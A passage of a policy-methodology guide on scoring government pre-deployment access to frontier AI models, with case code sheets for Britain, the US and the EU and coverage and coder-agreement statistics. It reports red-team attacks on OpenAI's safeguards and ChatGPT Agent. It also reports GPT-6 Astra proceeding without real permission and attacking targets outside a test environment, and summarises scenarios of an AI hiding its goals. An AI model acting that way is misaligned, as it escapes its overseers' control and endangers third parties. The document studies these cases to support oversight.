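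Kosiba was also speaking partly as a customer, because the NSA wants to buy and use advanced AI quickly. A separate directive from June told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff. A contract to use a model already on sale does not count as pre-deployment access. If the NSA gets an unreleased model for its own work, the coder should look for evidence that somebody tested it for dangerous capabilities, because analysts who use a model to summarise documents may learn little about how it could help an attacker.

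In August the White House told leading developers that it would exclude open-weight models from the programme, a gap that more staff would not close. The NSA can still test such a model after release, but whatever it finds, it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. Testing before release would therefore be especially valuable for these models.

The record needs separate rows for the NSA and CAISI. A classified NSA result on hacking is not evidence about biological weapons, and CAISI may not receive the result.

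### From the tester to the person who decides

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director who could take its findings to senior officials. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he started. He had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. AP reported in November that the head of NIST had since also been serving as CAISI's acting director.

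Staff can brief officials without a director, so a vacancy doesn't prove that findings don't reach officials. But it makes it less certain that somebody will argue for an unwelcome result when several departments disagree. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the officials who weighed in on the response included Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Politico reporting in Transformer. A CAISI finding would have had to reach one of them to affect what the government did.

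The planned move of three senior CAISI officials to the White House would shorten that route. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official said the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

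Critics told AP that the new arrangement could politicise the centre's work, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since evaluators who report to the White House are more likely to reach level 2, but outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable result from them. A coder can raise the capacity code because the evaluators are closer to the president, and record the loss of independence in the notes.

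According to Transformer, money alone probably would not solve the problem. Even with a budget as large as UK AISI's, CAISI might lack the authority to do its job, because no statute sets out its responsibilities. Until one does, CAISI's influence depends on which officials want to hear from it.

### What government tests have changed

The clearest evidence of changes is NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025), which says CAISI's work with UK AISI led to "concrete security improvements" at both companies. It leaves the details to the companies' own posts.

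OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In one, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and a computer on a customer's behalf, in July 2025. CAISI had early access, which helped its staff understand the system, and later attacked the released version. The staff found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites.

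At first CAISI thought the flaws were harmless, because OpenAI's other protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker. CAISI then found that an attack combining them with a weakness in the AI itself succeeded about half the time. It reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed it within one business day. If the testers had stopped after their first analysis, they would have reported the wrong conclusion, so the case is also evidence for longer testing windows.

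UK AISI's project on safeguards against biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous requests. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that the testers could keep working. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again.

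UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI repaired the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, or retrained the filters. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. An attack that worked across many requests had become difficult to find, and anyone developing one would probably have triggered enough warnings to get banned.

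| Test | What changed | When | Who connects the change with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI fixed two security flaws | After release, as far as the account shows | OpenAI, with general support from NIST |
| UK AISI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI strengthened its product settings, enforcement and filters | Before and around release | OpenAI |
| CAISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's systems, 2025 | Security improvements that NIST's statement doesn't describe | Not stated by NIST | NIST |
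| UK AISI on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | British ministers warned company leaders about cyber attacks | Before general release | British government |
| UK AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 | British cyber officials urged organisations to disconnect and repair systems | After release | British government |

OpenAI's account is good evidence that government testers found real faults, because companies rarely invent weaknesses in their own products. It is weaker evidence of how much safer the products became, because OpenAI chose which examples to publish, relayed UK AISI's favourable opinion itself, and didn't say how many of the reports led to fixes. OpenAI had also run more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard tests and worked with other outside testers, which may account for some of the overall improvement. The government testers still deserve credit for the specific repairs.

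The CAISI case also shows why the timing column matters. Early access apparently helped the testers find the flaws, but they attacked the released product, so customers may have been exposed until the fix. The coder should enter level 3 for capacity and note that the change came after launch. UK AISI's project is the better example of pre-deployment access leading to a change, since its repeated tests began two months before ChatGPT Agent came out.

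Delayed or restricted releases are harder to attribute. A coder should look for a finding that came before the change, a change that addresses the finding, and a statement from someone involved that connects the two. The main candidates from 2026 don't clearly meet that standard:

- OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners at the government's request while CAISI was testing it. The government therefore altered the release, but a request and a test in the same weeks don't show that a test result prompted the request.
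- The export letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, but reportedly owed little to CAISI's tests.
- Anthropic may have strengthened Fable 5's safeguards after government testers attacked them before launch, but the peer's complaint in the June Lords debate suggests that some weaknesses remained.

The entry for the first case should be "release altered, link to test unknown". For the other two, the coder should record the reported limits on the tests' influence without treating them as proof that the tests changed nothing. A repair before release leaves little public trace, because customers never see the weaker version. A developer may also postpone a launch it had not announced. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that government tests don't affect releases.

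### Who can check the result?

For most of 2026, outsiders could learn less and less about the American tests. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the announcement of the May agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. This was probably because White House officials, according to the Journal's June report in Hindustan Times, had told CAISI to take it down while they finished the executive order.

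More importantly, the Journal reported in the same article that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI could continue testing and working with other agencies. Later summaries that call the centre "restricted" can wrongly suggest that testing stopped. Based on the Journal's account, the instruction doesn't lower the capacity code, but the column for outside checking should change to "no" for unpublished tests from June 2026.

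The halt in publishing reports continued after officials called the framework final in August. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports that month, and in November AP still described the centre as having stopped publishing. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents on the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

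Some secrecy is reasonable. A full report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and publishing the test questions would let developers train on them. But UK AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn, so a government can publish useful findings about a dangerous model without releasing everything. CAISI's published work had also served American interests. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praised the centre for showing publicly how leading Chinese models compared with American ones.

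The NSA's part of the process is even harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Suppose the secret standard requires completing five of ten hacking tasks, and a model completes four. If the director changes a task or lowers the pass mark to four, an outsider who learns only that the model is now covered can't tell whether the model improved or the standard changed.

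The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres it already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for the trusted partners who get early access to covered models. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would add delay and expense but considers both manageable.

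The proposal would make technical errors easier to catch. It would do less about political pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint and fund the agency's checkers. The threshold would also stay classified. In the record, a review by one of these centres would count as a check by another body but not by the public.

### Does testing without authority mainly help developers?

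A government test can improve a developer's reputation even if the government has no power over the product and the developer still decides when to release it. Customers who hear that officials examined a model may assume the officials approved it, although the British institute refuses to call any system safe. OpenAI lists greater trust in its systems among the benefits of outside analysis.

AP quotes two critics. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center says that letting companies police their own models while the government's role stays unclear weakens independent checks on them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what government testing is for if the largest companies are also building their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators.

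The tests would do harm on balance only if they reassured people enough to reduce demands for stronger rules. That is possible, but the demands continued in 2026. Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. The group was considering how officials could verify safety claims and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Members of Congress also proposed compulsory reviews. None of this had given the government a new power.

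Supporters of testing say that a government needs the knowledge testing provides, whether or not it can stop a release. The March 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *On the US AI Safety Institute* argued that the federal government should be able to measure whether advanced AI could help determined attackers cause catastrophic harm. The essay favored more money for the institute but a "nonregulatory role". It also pointed out that if the government closed the institute, it would have to rebuild the same capability elsewhere.

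Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made a similar argument about intelligence agencies. He said it would be "insane" for them not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), and he wanted the Commerce Department involved too. Axios reported in May that some White House officials had favoured giving the government first access without the power to block a release. A veto also has drawbacks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation.

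Knowing what a model can do could help a government even if it can't veto the release. For example, a government might get a model 30 days before release. After ten days, its testers discover that the model can find a serious flaw in software that many hospitals use. They tell the software company, which produces a repair in a week, leaving hospitals 13 days to install it before the release. The developer releases the model on schedule, but fewer hospitals are vulnerable to an attacker who uses it. The finding can stay classified as long as officials are allowed to tell the software company about the flaw.

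This defence works for problems that somebody else can repair. It works much less well for a model that could help make a biological weapon, because a country can't protect its population from a new disease in 30 days. The useful response there is probably to strengthen the model's safeguards or delay its release, and for that the government needs either the developer's cooperation or the power to insist. A veto therefore matters more for this kind of danger.

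Even for cyber attacks, the warning has to reach the people who run the systems. Britain's public advice could do that. In the United States, a weakened CISA may struggle to pass warnings on, and a hospital technician without a clearance can't read a classified report. If there is evidence that the NSA tested a model in secret, but no warning, repair or change to government systems appears, the coder should enter "at least 1", and "unknown" for anything the agency did with the result.

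## Scoring real cases and combining the codes

A code sheet has one line for each scale. Each sheet describes one government, one developer, one model and one date, normally the day the first outside users got the model. If the arrangement changes, the coder starts a new sheet and keeps the old one. "Britain tests Anthropic's models" is too broad to code on a sheet, because in 2026 it was true of some models and false of at least one.

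### The code sheet

| Line | Scale | Formal column | Actual column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 0 (none) to 4 (enforceable power) | What obliges or induces the developer | – |
| Power before release | Yes or no | Whether the government could insist | – |
| Depth | 0 (documents only) to 4 (weights or staff inside) | What the documents allow | What the testers received |
| Timing | 0 (after release) to 3 (during development), and days | What the documents allow | When access began |
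| Revocability | 0 (at will) to 3 (legislation or a court) | What it would take to end access | – |
| Capacity | 0 (cannot test) to 3 (has changed something) | – | What the government did with its access |
| Outside check | Yes or no | – | Whether anybody else can check the result |

Legal basis and revocability describe the arrangement, so they go in the formal column even when the evidence for them is an event, such as a threat.

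Economists who study central banks have long separated law from practice in this way. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries. They measured practice separately, partly by counting how often each bank changed its governor. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. In industrial countries, greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries it was not, but governor turnover helped explain inflation, which a coder using only the statutes would have missed.

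Every entry needs a source and a confidence grade:

- A: the government and the developer both confirm it, or the text of the law or agreement is public.
- B: one of them confirms it on the record.
- C: the press reports it from unnamed sources.
- D: the coder infers it.

UK AISI's July 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol get an A for depth because the institute disclosed that it had turned off key safeguards, and OpenAI wrote separately that the testers had "disabled the model's cyber classifiers". Coverage in several newspapers that all repeat one report gets only a C.

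The entries 0, "none" and "unknown" are easy to confuse. A 0 describes access that exists; for example, a depth of 0 means that officials read the developer's documents. "None" means that the government did not get the model, and "unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

### The United States and o1, 5 December 2024

| Line | Formal | Source, grade | Actual | Source, grade |
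|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2 | NIST and OpenAI, A | – | – |
| Power before release | No | No statute gave one, A | – | – |
| Depth | Unknown | NIST withheld the memorandum | At least 1 | Joint report, B |
| Timing | Unknown | NIST withheld the memorandum | At least 1, days unknown | Joint report, B |
| Revocability | At most 1 | Unpublished terms, D | – | – |
| Capacity | – | – | 2 | Joint report, B |
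| Outside check | – | – | Yes | Joint report, A |

Depth is the hardest code to score here, and "at least 1" is safer than 2. The institutes tested an early version that lacked some planned safeguards, which is normally enough for level 2, but they didn't report which safeguards were missing or how often the model refused. If only monitoring tools were missing, the testers may have had little more access than a customer.

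Capacity is 2 because OpenAI received the initial findings before release. Nobody has linked a change in o1 to those findings. The notes should mention that the early version's tool use was faulty, which limited what the tests could find.

Britain took part in the same tests but needs its own coding sheet. Its legal basis would be coded 1, because in December 2024 neither UK AISI nor OpenAI had disclosed a written agreement. Their public memorandum came seven months later. Two governments can therefore get different codes even when they test the same version of a model in the same weeks.

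### Britain and GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026

| Line | Formal | Source, grade | Actual | Source, grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2 | Memorandum of July 2025, A | – | – |
| Power before release | No | Minister's statements, B | – | – |
| Depth | Unknown | Testing terms may be unpublished | 2 | OpenAI's system card, B |
| Timing | Unknown | Testing terms may be unpublished | At least 1, days unknown | System card and Cabinet Office, A |
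| Revocability | 0 | Reported White House request, C | – | – |
| Capacity | – | – | 2 | OpenAI's system card, B |
| Outside check | – | – | Yes | System card and UK AISI's post, A |

A month before the release, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). This supports scoring power before release as "no". A new law would require a new sheet.

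The evidence for depth comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). UK AISI found that Astra sometimes asked for permission, received only automated messages and went ahead anyway. In some of those cases, Astra recognised the messages as automated "in its raw chain-of-thought", so the testers could evidently read the full reasoning trace. The card also cites UK AISI's results for Astra with its reasoning turned off, a setting that OpenAI has no plans to offer customers. The card doesn't mention fine-tuning or internals, so the depth entry stays at 2.

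ITPro quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that the institute had tested Astra "before public release", which could also describe a test that began after selected customers had the model. The system card makes such a late test unlikely. It is dated 3 September, the release date in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and includes UK AISI's findings, which its change log doesn't list as a later addition. OpenAI therefore very probably had the findings by that date, but not necessarily seven days earlier, as level 2 requires.

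The tests found a serious problem. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so UK AISI was unsure how far the results would apply to real networks. Capacity is 2 because the findings reached OpenAI. It would rise to 3 if UK AISI or OpenAI linked a change in the model or its safeguards to those findings.

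### Britain and Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026

| Line | Formal | Source, grade | Actual | Source, grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2 | Memorandum of February 2025, A | – | – |
| Power before release | No | Minister's statements, B | – | – |
| Depth | Unknown | Testing terms may be unpublished | None | De Zoete's letter and Anthropic's launch statement, A |
| Timing | Unknown | Testing terms may be unpublished | None before release | Same, A |
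| Revocability | 0 | Anthropic withheld the model without penalty, B | – | – |
| Capacity | – | – | Not applicable | – |
| Outside check | – | – | Not applicable | – |

The formal scores match those for Astra on every line. Anyone who coded only agreements and laws would have recorded the same British access to both models, although Britain tested one and never received the other before release.

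The reported White House request doesn't raise the legal basis to 3. That level is for pressure on a developer to accept the testing government's wishes, and this request would have pushed Anthropic to go against them. Capacity isn't 0 either, because that score would mean UK AISI had the model but couldn't test it properly.

The Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* reports that Anthropic sold a second product, Fable 5.1, which used the same base model as Mythos 5.1 but had stricter safeguards. If UK AISI examined Fable 5.1, it may have learned something about Mythos 5.1. That examination would belong on a separate sheet, because Fable's safeguards could have hidden the abilities in Mythos that worried officials.

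### The European Union and GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026

This sheet assumes that OpenAI placed Astra on the EU market, which the coder should confirm first.

| Line | Formal | Source, grade | Actual | Source, grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 4 | AI Act, A | – | – |
| Power before release | No, but disputable | Reading of the AI Act, D | – | – |
| Depth | At least 1 | AI Act, A | Unknown | – |
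| Timing | 0 | Reading of the AI Act, D | Unknown | – |
| Revocability | 2 | AI Act and the June export letter, D | – | – |
| Capacity | – | – | Unknown | – |
| Outside check | – | – | Unknown | – |

The EU has the strongest legal basis of the four cases but no known access. When OpenAI released Astra, the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only 32 days. Its AI Office may have asked for access confidentially, or OpenAI may have offered it, so the entry in the actual column is "unknown" rather than "none".

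The AI Act allows requests for source code, but the depth scale has no level for source code, so the depth code is "at least 1", the most that is certain. For revocability, the Act alone would score 3, but the American government could probably interrupt access with a formal order, so the overall code is 2.

### Coverage when some answers are missing

When the coder doesn't know whether the government tested certain models before release, they can calculate a lower bound on coverage (the share of frontier releases tested beforehand) by counting those models as untested, and an upper bound by counting them as tested.

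| Release in September 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Unknown |

Coverage of these five releases is at least 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, and at most (1 + 3) ÷ 5, or 80%.

The three unknowns remain unresolved. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* links them to the request that Politico described, but adds "if confirmed", and neither company had replied by publication. The part of OpenAI's system card on GPT-6 Sol and Luna names no government tester, and UK AISI's list of posts up to 26 October mentioned none of the three. This fits 20% coverage better than 80%, but a lack of mentions is weak evidence, so the bounds are unchanged. Anyone who uses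 these numbers should first check whether a company, the institute or Parliament has settled any of the three, since each answer would narrow the range by 20 percentage points.

Which models belong on the list depends on how strictly "frontier" is defined. OpenAI reports that on a test of newly disclosed software flaws, Astra gained full control in 31.5% of cases, Sol in 5.5% and Luna in none. A strict definition would exclude Luna and perhaps Sol, while a looser one might add Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whose status before release is also unknown.

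| Releases counted | Tested | Not tested | Unknown | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five above | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% to 80% |
| Without Luna | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% to 75% |
| Without Luna and Sol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% to 67% |
| The five, Fable 5.1 and Argon | 1 | 1 | 5 | 14% to 86% |

The coder should finalize the list of models before looking up who tested which ones, or the selection may be biased toward a preferred answer. Reporting the midpoint is also a mistake, because a range of 20% to 80% doesn't make 50% the most likely value. The range also isn't a confidence interval like the one for interruptions, because no probability is attached to it.

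### Three ways of combining the codes

Users often want one number per case. Munck and Verkuilen (2002) argued in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy*, a critique of the main democracy indices, that the rule for combining scores into one number should follow from a theory of how the parts relate, and that researchers should publish the separate scores so that others can try different rules.

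Averaging lets a high score on one line make up for a low score on another, while taking the lowest score prevents this. In *Social Science Concepts*, Goertz (2006) argues that the choice depends on how the concept is structured. If every part is necessary, the lowest score sets the value, but if the parts can replace one another, it makes sense to add their scores.

In an invented example, Country P has a strict access law but no qualified testers, while Country Q has a voluntary agreement and a competent institute. The coder divides each score by the maximum for its scale to make the scales comparable.

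| Line | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Depth | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Timing | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Revocability | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Capacity | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Lowest score | 0.00 | 0.33 |

P ranks above Q by average score but below it by lowest score. Q should rank higher when the question is what the government knows today, because P's testers can't use the access the law gives them. But P could hire testers within a year or two, while Q might lose its access next month, so ranking by the average is defensible for a longer forecast.

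Both rules do badly on the real cases. Taking the lowest score gives Britain 0 for Astra, because of revocability, and also 0 for Mythos 5.1, so this rule doesn't distinguish a government that tested a model from one that never received it. The average is imprecise when scores are unknown. If the EU's actual depth, timing and capacity could each be anything from zero to the maximum, its average for Astra lies between 0.33 and 0.93, a range too wide to be useful.

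Dividing by the maximum also implicitly treats the levels as evenly spaced. The levels are ranks, and nothing shows that the step from documents to ordinary queries is worth as much as the step from fine-tuning to weights.

The best default is therefore the profile, meaning all the lines side by side without a total. When a scenario needs a yes or no, the coder can set a pass mark on only the lines that bear on the question. Suppose the question is whether a government's findings could have changed a model before release. That plausibly requires at least 2 on depth, timing and capacity. The answers are:

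- The United States and o1: unknown, because depth and timing are both "at least 1".
- Britain and Astra: unknown, but only because of timing. The date on which OpenAI received the findings would settle it.
- Britain and Mythos 5.1: no.
- The EU and Astra: unknown.

Even with three unknowns out of four, the coding is useful because the profile shows which missing fact to look for in each case, which a total would have hidden.

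### Checking that coders agree

If two people read the same sources and enter different scores, the definitions need work. The simplest check is the percentage of entries on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance, especially when most models get the same score. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, corrects for this. It compares the disagreement observed, *D*<sub>o</sub>, with the disagreement that chance would produce, *D*<sub>e</sub>:

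α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> ÷ *D*<sub>e</sub>

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two coders score depth for ten models:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second coder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

They disagree on models 4 and 9, so *D*<sub>o</sub> is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20. *D*<sub>e</sub> is the chance that two of the 20 scores, picked at random, differ. With four 0s, eight 1s and eight 2s, that chance is 256 ÷ 380, or 0.67. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.70, which is lower than the raw agreement rate of 80%.

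That version treats every disagreement as equally bad. The depth scale is ordered, so the ordinal version is better, because it penalises a disagreement more when the two scores are further apart. Here both disagreements are between neighbouring levels, and the ordinal alpha is 0.79. Krippendorff suggested relying on data only when alpha is 0.80 or above, and drawing tentative conclusions down to about 0.67. Ten models are too few to take these limits literally. If the second coder had given model 9 a 1, the simple alpha would have risen from 0.70 to 0.85.

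The use of "unknown" needs a separate check. Alpha excludes any model that only one coder scored, so it doesn't measure disagreement about whether the evidence supports a score at all. Suppose there were two more models that one coder scored and the other marked "unknown". The coders would agree on whether the score was known or unknown for 10 of 12 models, or 83%. But alpha for that question would be about −0.05, slightly worse than chance, because they never agreed on which models were unknown. So much access data is missing that this alpha may matter more than the alpha for the scores.

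The coders should work separately and keep their first scores. If they settle their differences before calculating alpha, the result won't measure how well they agreed independently.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake to make is coding an announcement as access. On 12 October, Narayan announced that Britain had retained access to the most powerful models. This doesn't justify changing Claude Opus 5.5 from "unknown" to "yes", because the model had already been out for 20 days and a promise about future access could not give Britain a test before its release. An announcement can change the formal column, but a change to the actual column requires a named model and evidence of a test.

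It is just as easy to assume that what one developer does applies to all of them. When asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office pointed to UK AISI's test of Astra, which did happen but involved another company's model. A developer may also treat its own models differently. Anthropic gave UK AISI Mythos Preview to test in April but left the institute out five months later. Similar names add to the confusion. ITPro called the April model Mythos 5, which is a different model that came out in June.

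Double-counting between legal basis and revocability is harder to see. A statute puts a developer at level 4 for legal basis and usually makes access harder to end, so one law usually raises both lines. If Parliament had passed an access law covering Astra, Britain's legal basis would have gone from 2 to 4 and its revocability from 0 to 2. If we count "at least 1" for timing as 1, the average of the five lines would have risen from 0.40 to 0.63, although the testers would have seen nothing new. Without revocability, the average of the other four would have risen only from 0.50 to 0.63. Munck and Verkuilen call this kind of overlap redundancy. A profile can keep both lines because they measure different things, but a total should include only one.

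Some of the best-documented tests fall outside the definition. UK AISI's cyber tests of July 2026 comprised 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models had already been released, so the tests don't count toward coverage.

A coder can also mistakenly credit a government with access that another organization had. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research had three days for its tests, with the model's reasoning visible for two of them, and that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had a helpful-only version. Neither detail belongs on the coding sheet for the British government. Summaries can also obscure what access a government had. Burges Salmon, a law firm, attributed the 2025 work by the British and American institutes on OpenAI's products to "comprehensive pre-deployment access". By OpenAI's own account, the American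 testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the version already on sale.

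## Using the codes in scenarios

A code sheet describes one government's access to one model on one date. A scenario may cover dozens of models over several years, so its writer needs a shorter way to describe access and some idea of how quickly access can change.

### How published scenarios treat access

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), prepared for the 2023 Bletchley summit, scores five futures from 1 to 5 on five uncertainties, one of which is labelled "Access". Here the term means who controls AI systems and how easily people can use them, not whether governments can test them. The future with highly capable open-source models scores 5 on Access, although a government there might see a model no earlier than anyone else. The summaries mention testing mainly as a difficulty. In one future, for example, a system may be too general for anyone to evaluate it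 for every use.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030, and government access isn't part of the framework. Pairing each scenario with each of four access levels would give 16 combinations.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the first set, explicitly covers access in one of its five scenarios, "Take-Off". The American government gets the leading systems first. Its Five Eyes intelligence allies, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. If the public is six months behind the American government and the two waits are equal, Britain gets a model three months before its public release. Britain's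 access would look good in the timing code, which doesn't show that the Americans got the model three months earlier still.

In "Take-Off", access affects which countries have power but doesn't prevent disaster. The leading system hides its goals, and people under pressure to win a race dismiss the warnings. In the other four futures, access is at most implied. In "Augmented Growth", for example, allies agree on safety standards but struggle to confirm that countries comply, a problem that access to models could ease.

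*AI 2027*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, also makes access explicit. Its fictional American developer has agreed to share models with the British institute before deployment, but counts only external deployment, so Britain knows nothing about the models the company uses internally. American officials learn much more and eventually join a committee that oversees the company. The story splits into two endings when that committee decides whether to slow down. Officials have the same access before the split, so access makes the choice possible but doesn't determine it.

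Access matters most in Belfield's proposals for governing AI. Safety institutes test models through a controlled interface, or perhaps with access to the weights, and regulators eventually use the results to decide whether a developer may release a model. Regulators can also demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. A developer that refuses oversight can lose access to the advanced chips it needs for its next model.

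| Scenario set | Government access to models | Does it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | Absent from the five uncertainties | No |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Absent from the framework | No |
| Government Office for Science, "Take-Off" | Explicit | It changes which countries have power, but doesn't prevent the loss of control |
| *AI 2027* | Explicit | It lets American officials make the decisive choice |
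| Belfield | Explicit | Yes, because tests can stop a release |

### Reducing the code sheet to four states

The five scales and two yes/no lines on the code sheet allow 6,400 combinations, even without separate formal and actual columns, but most scenarios need only four states. The coder works down the table and stops at the first test the government meets.

| State | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
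| Insider | Depth of at least 3 and timing of 3 for a leading developer's models | The United States in "Take-Off" |
| Inspector | Legal basis of 4 | The EU, December 2026 |
| Guest | Tested at least one frontier model before release in the past 12 months | Britain, December 2026 |
| Outsider | None of the above | A country that relies on other governments' published results |

The four states omit several details that a scenario should record. An Inspector may have power only over models already on sale, so the scenario should keep the yes/no code for power before release. A Guest may have tested one model or twenty, so the scenario should also include a coverage figure. It should record capacity separately, because a government in any of the four states may be unable to act on what it learns.

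The writer also has to decide which changes belong to the scenario and which are policies to test in it. The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its scenarios so that departments could try their own ideas in each one. Under that design, a scenario could have Washington stop sharing models, but it would leave out a British access law, because a department might want to test one.

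### Removing impossible combinations

In a cross-consistency analysis, scenario planners list the values that each variable can take, check every pair of values from different variables, and remove any combination that contains a contradictory pair. The Government Office for Science used a similar method for its first set of scenarios. Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each produced 32 combinations. Testing the outcomes against one another reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

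Checking pairs saves more work in larger tables. Six uncertainties with five values each produce 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

A smaller example concerns Britain's access to American models. Its three variables have three values each:

- Legal basis: voluntary, under pressure, or compelled by a British law that covers the model.
- Relations with Washington: the American government leaves sharing to the companies, rations models among its allies, or has a treaty with Britain that requires notice before access ends.
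- Revocability: 0 (at will), 1 (notice or visible cost) or 2 (a formal order). Level 3 is unavailable because a formal American order could interrupt access under any of these arrangements.

That makes 27 combinations and, in a table this small, also 27 pairs. Six of the pairs are contradictory:

- Voluntary access and access under pressure can't score 2, because the developer could end either without a change in the law.
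- Compelled access can't score 0 or 1, because Washington would need a formal order to interrupt it.
- Revocability can't be 1 without a treaty, whether Washington rations models or leaves sharing to the companies. A request is enough to end voluntary or pressured access, which therefore scores 0, while compelled access scores 2.

Removing these pairs leaves 11 combinations, one of which is still impossible: access given under pressure, with a treaty in place, that anyone can end at will. Any two of these values can occur together, but all three cannot, because to end the access the developer would have to accept a known loss and Washington would have to give notice. Checking pairs can miss contradictions like this, so somebody has to read the remaining combinations in full.

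The table shows the revocability scores that remain.

| | Washington leaves sharing to companies | Washington rations models | Treaty with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Under pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compelled | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In eight of the nine cells, the other two variables determine revocability, so a scenario writer can usually leave it out of the matrix and look it up in the table. Better relations without a treaty don't raise the score. They make an interruption less likely, but a new official could still end access with a phone call.

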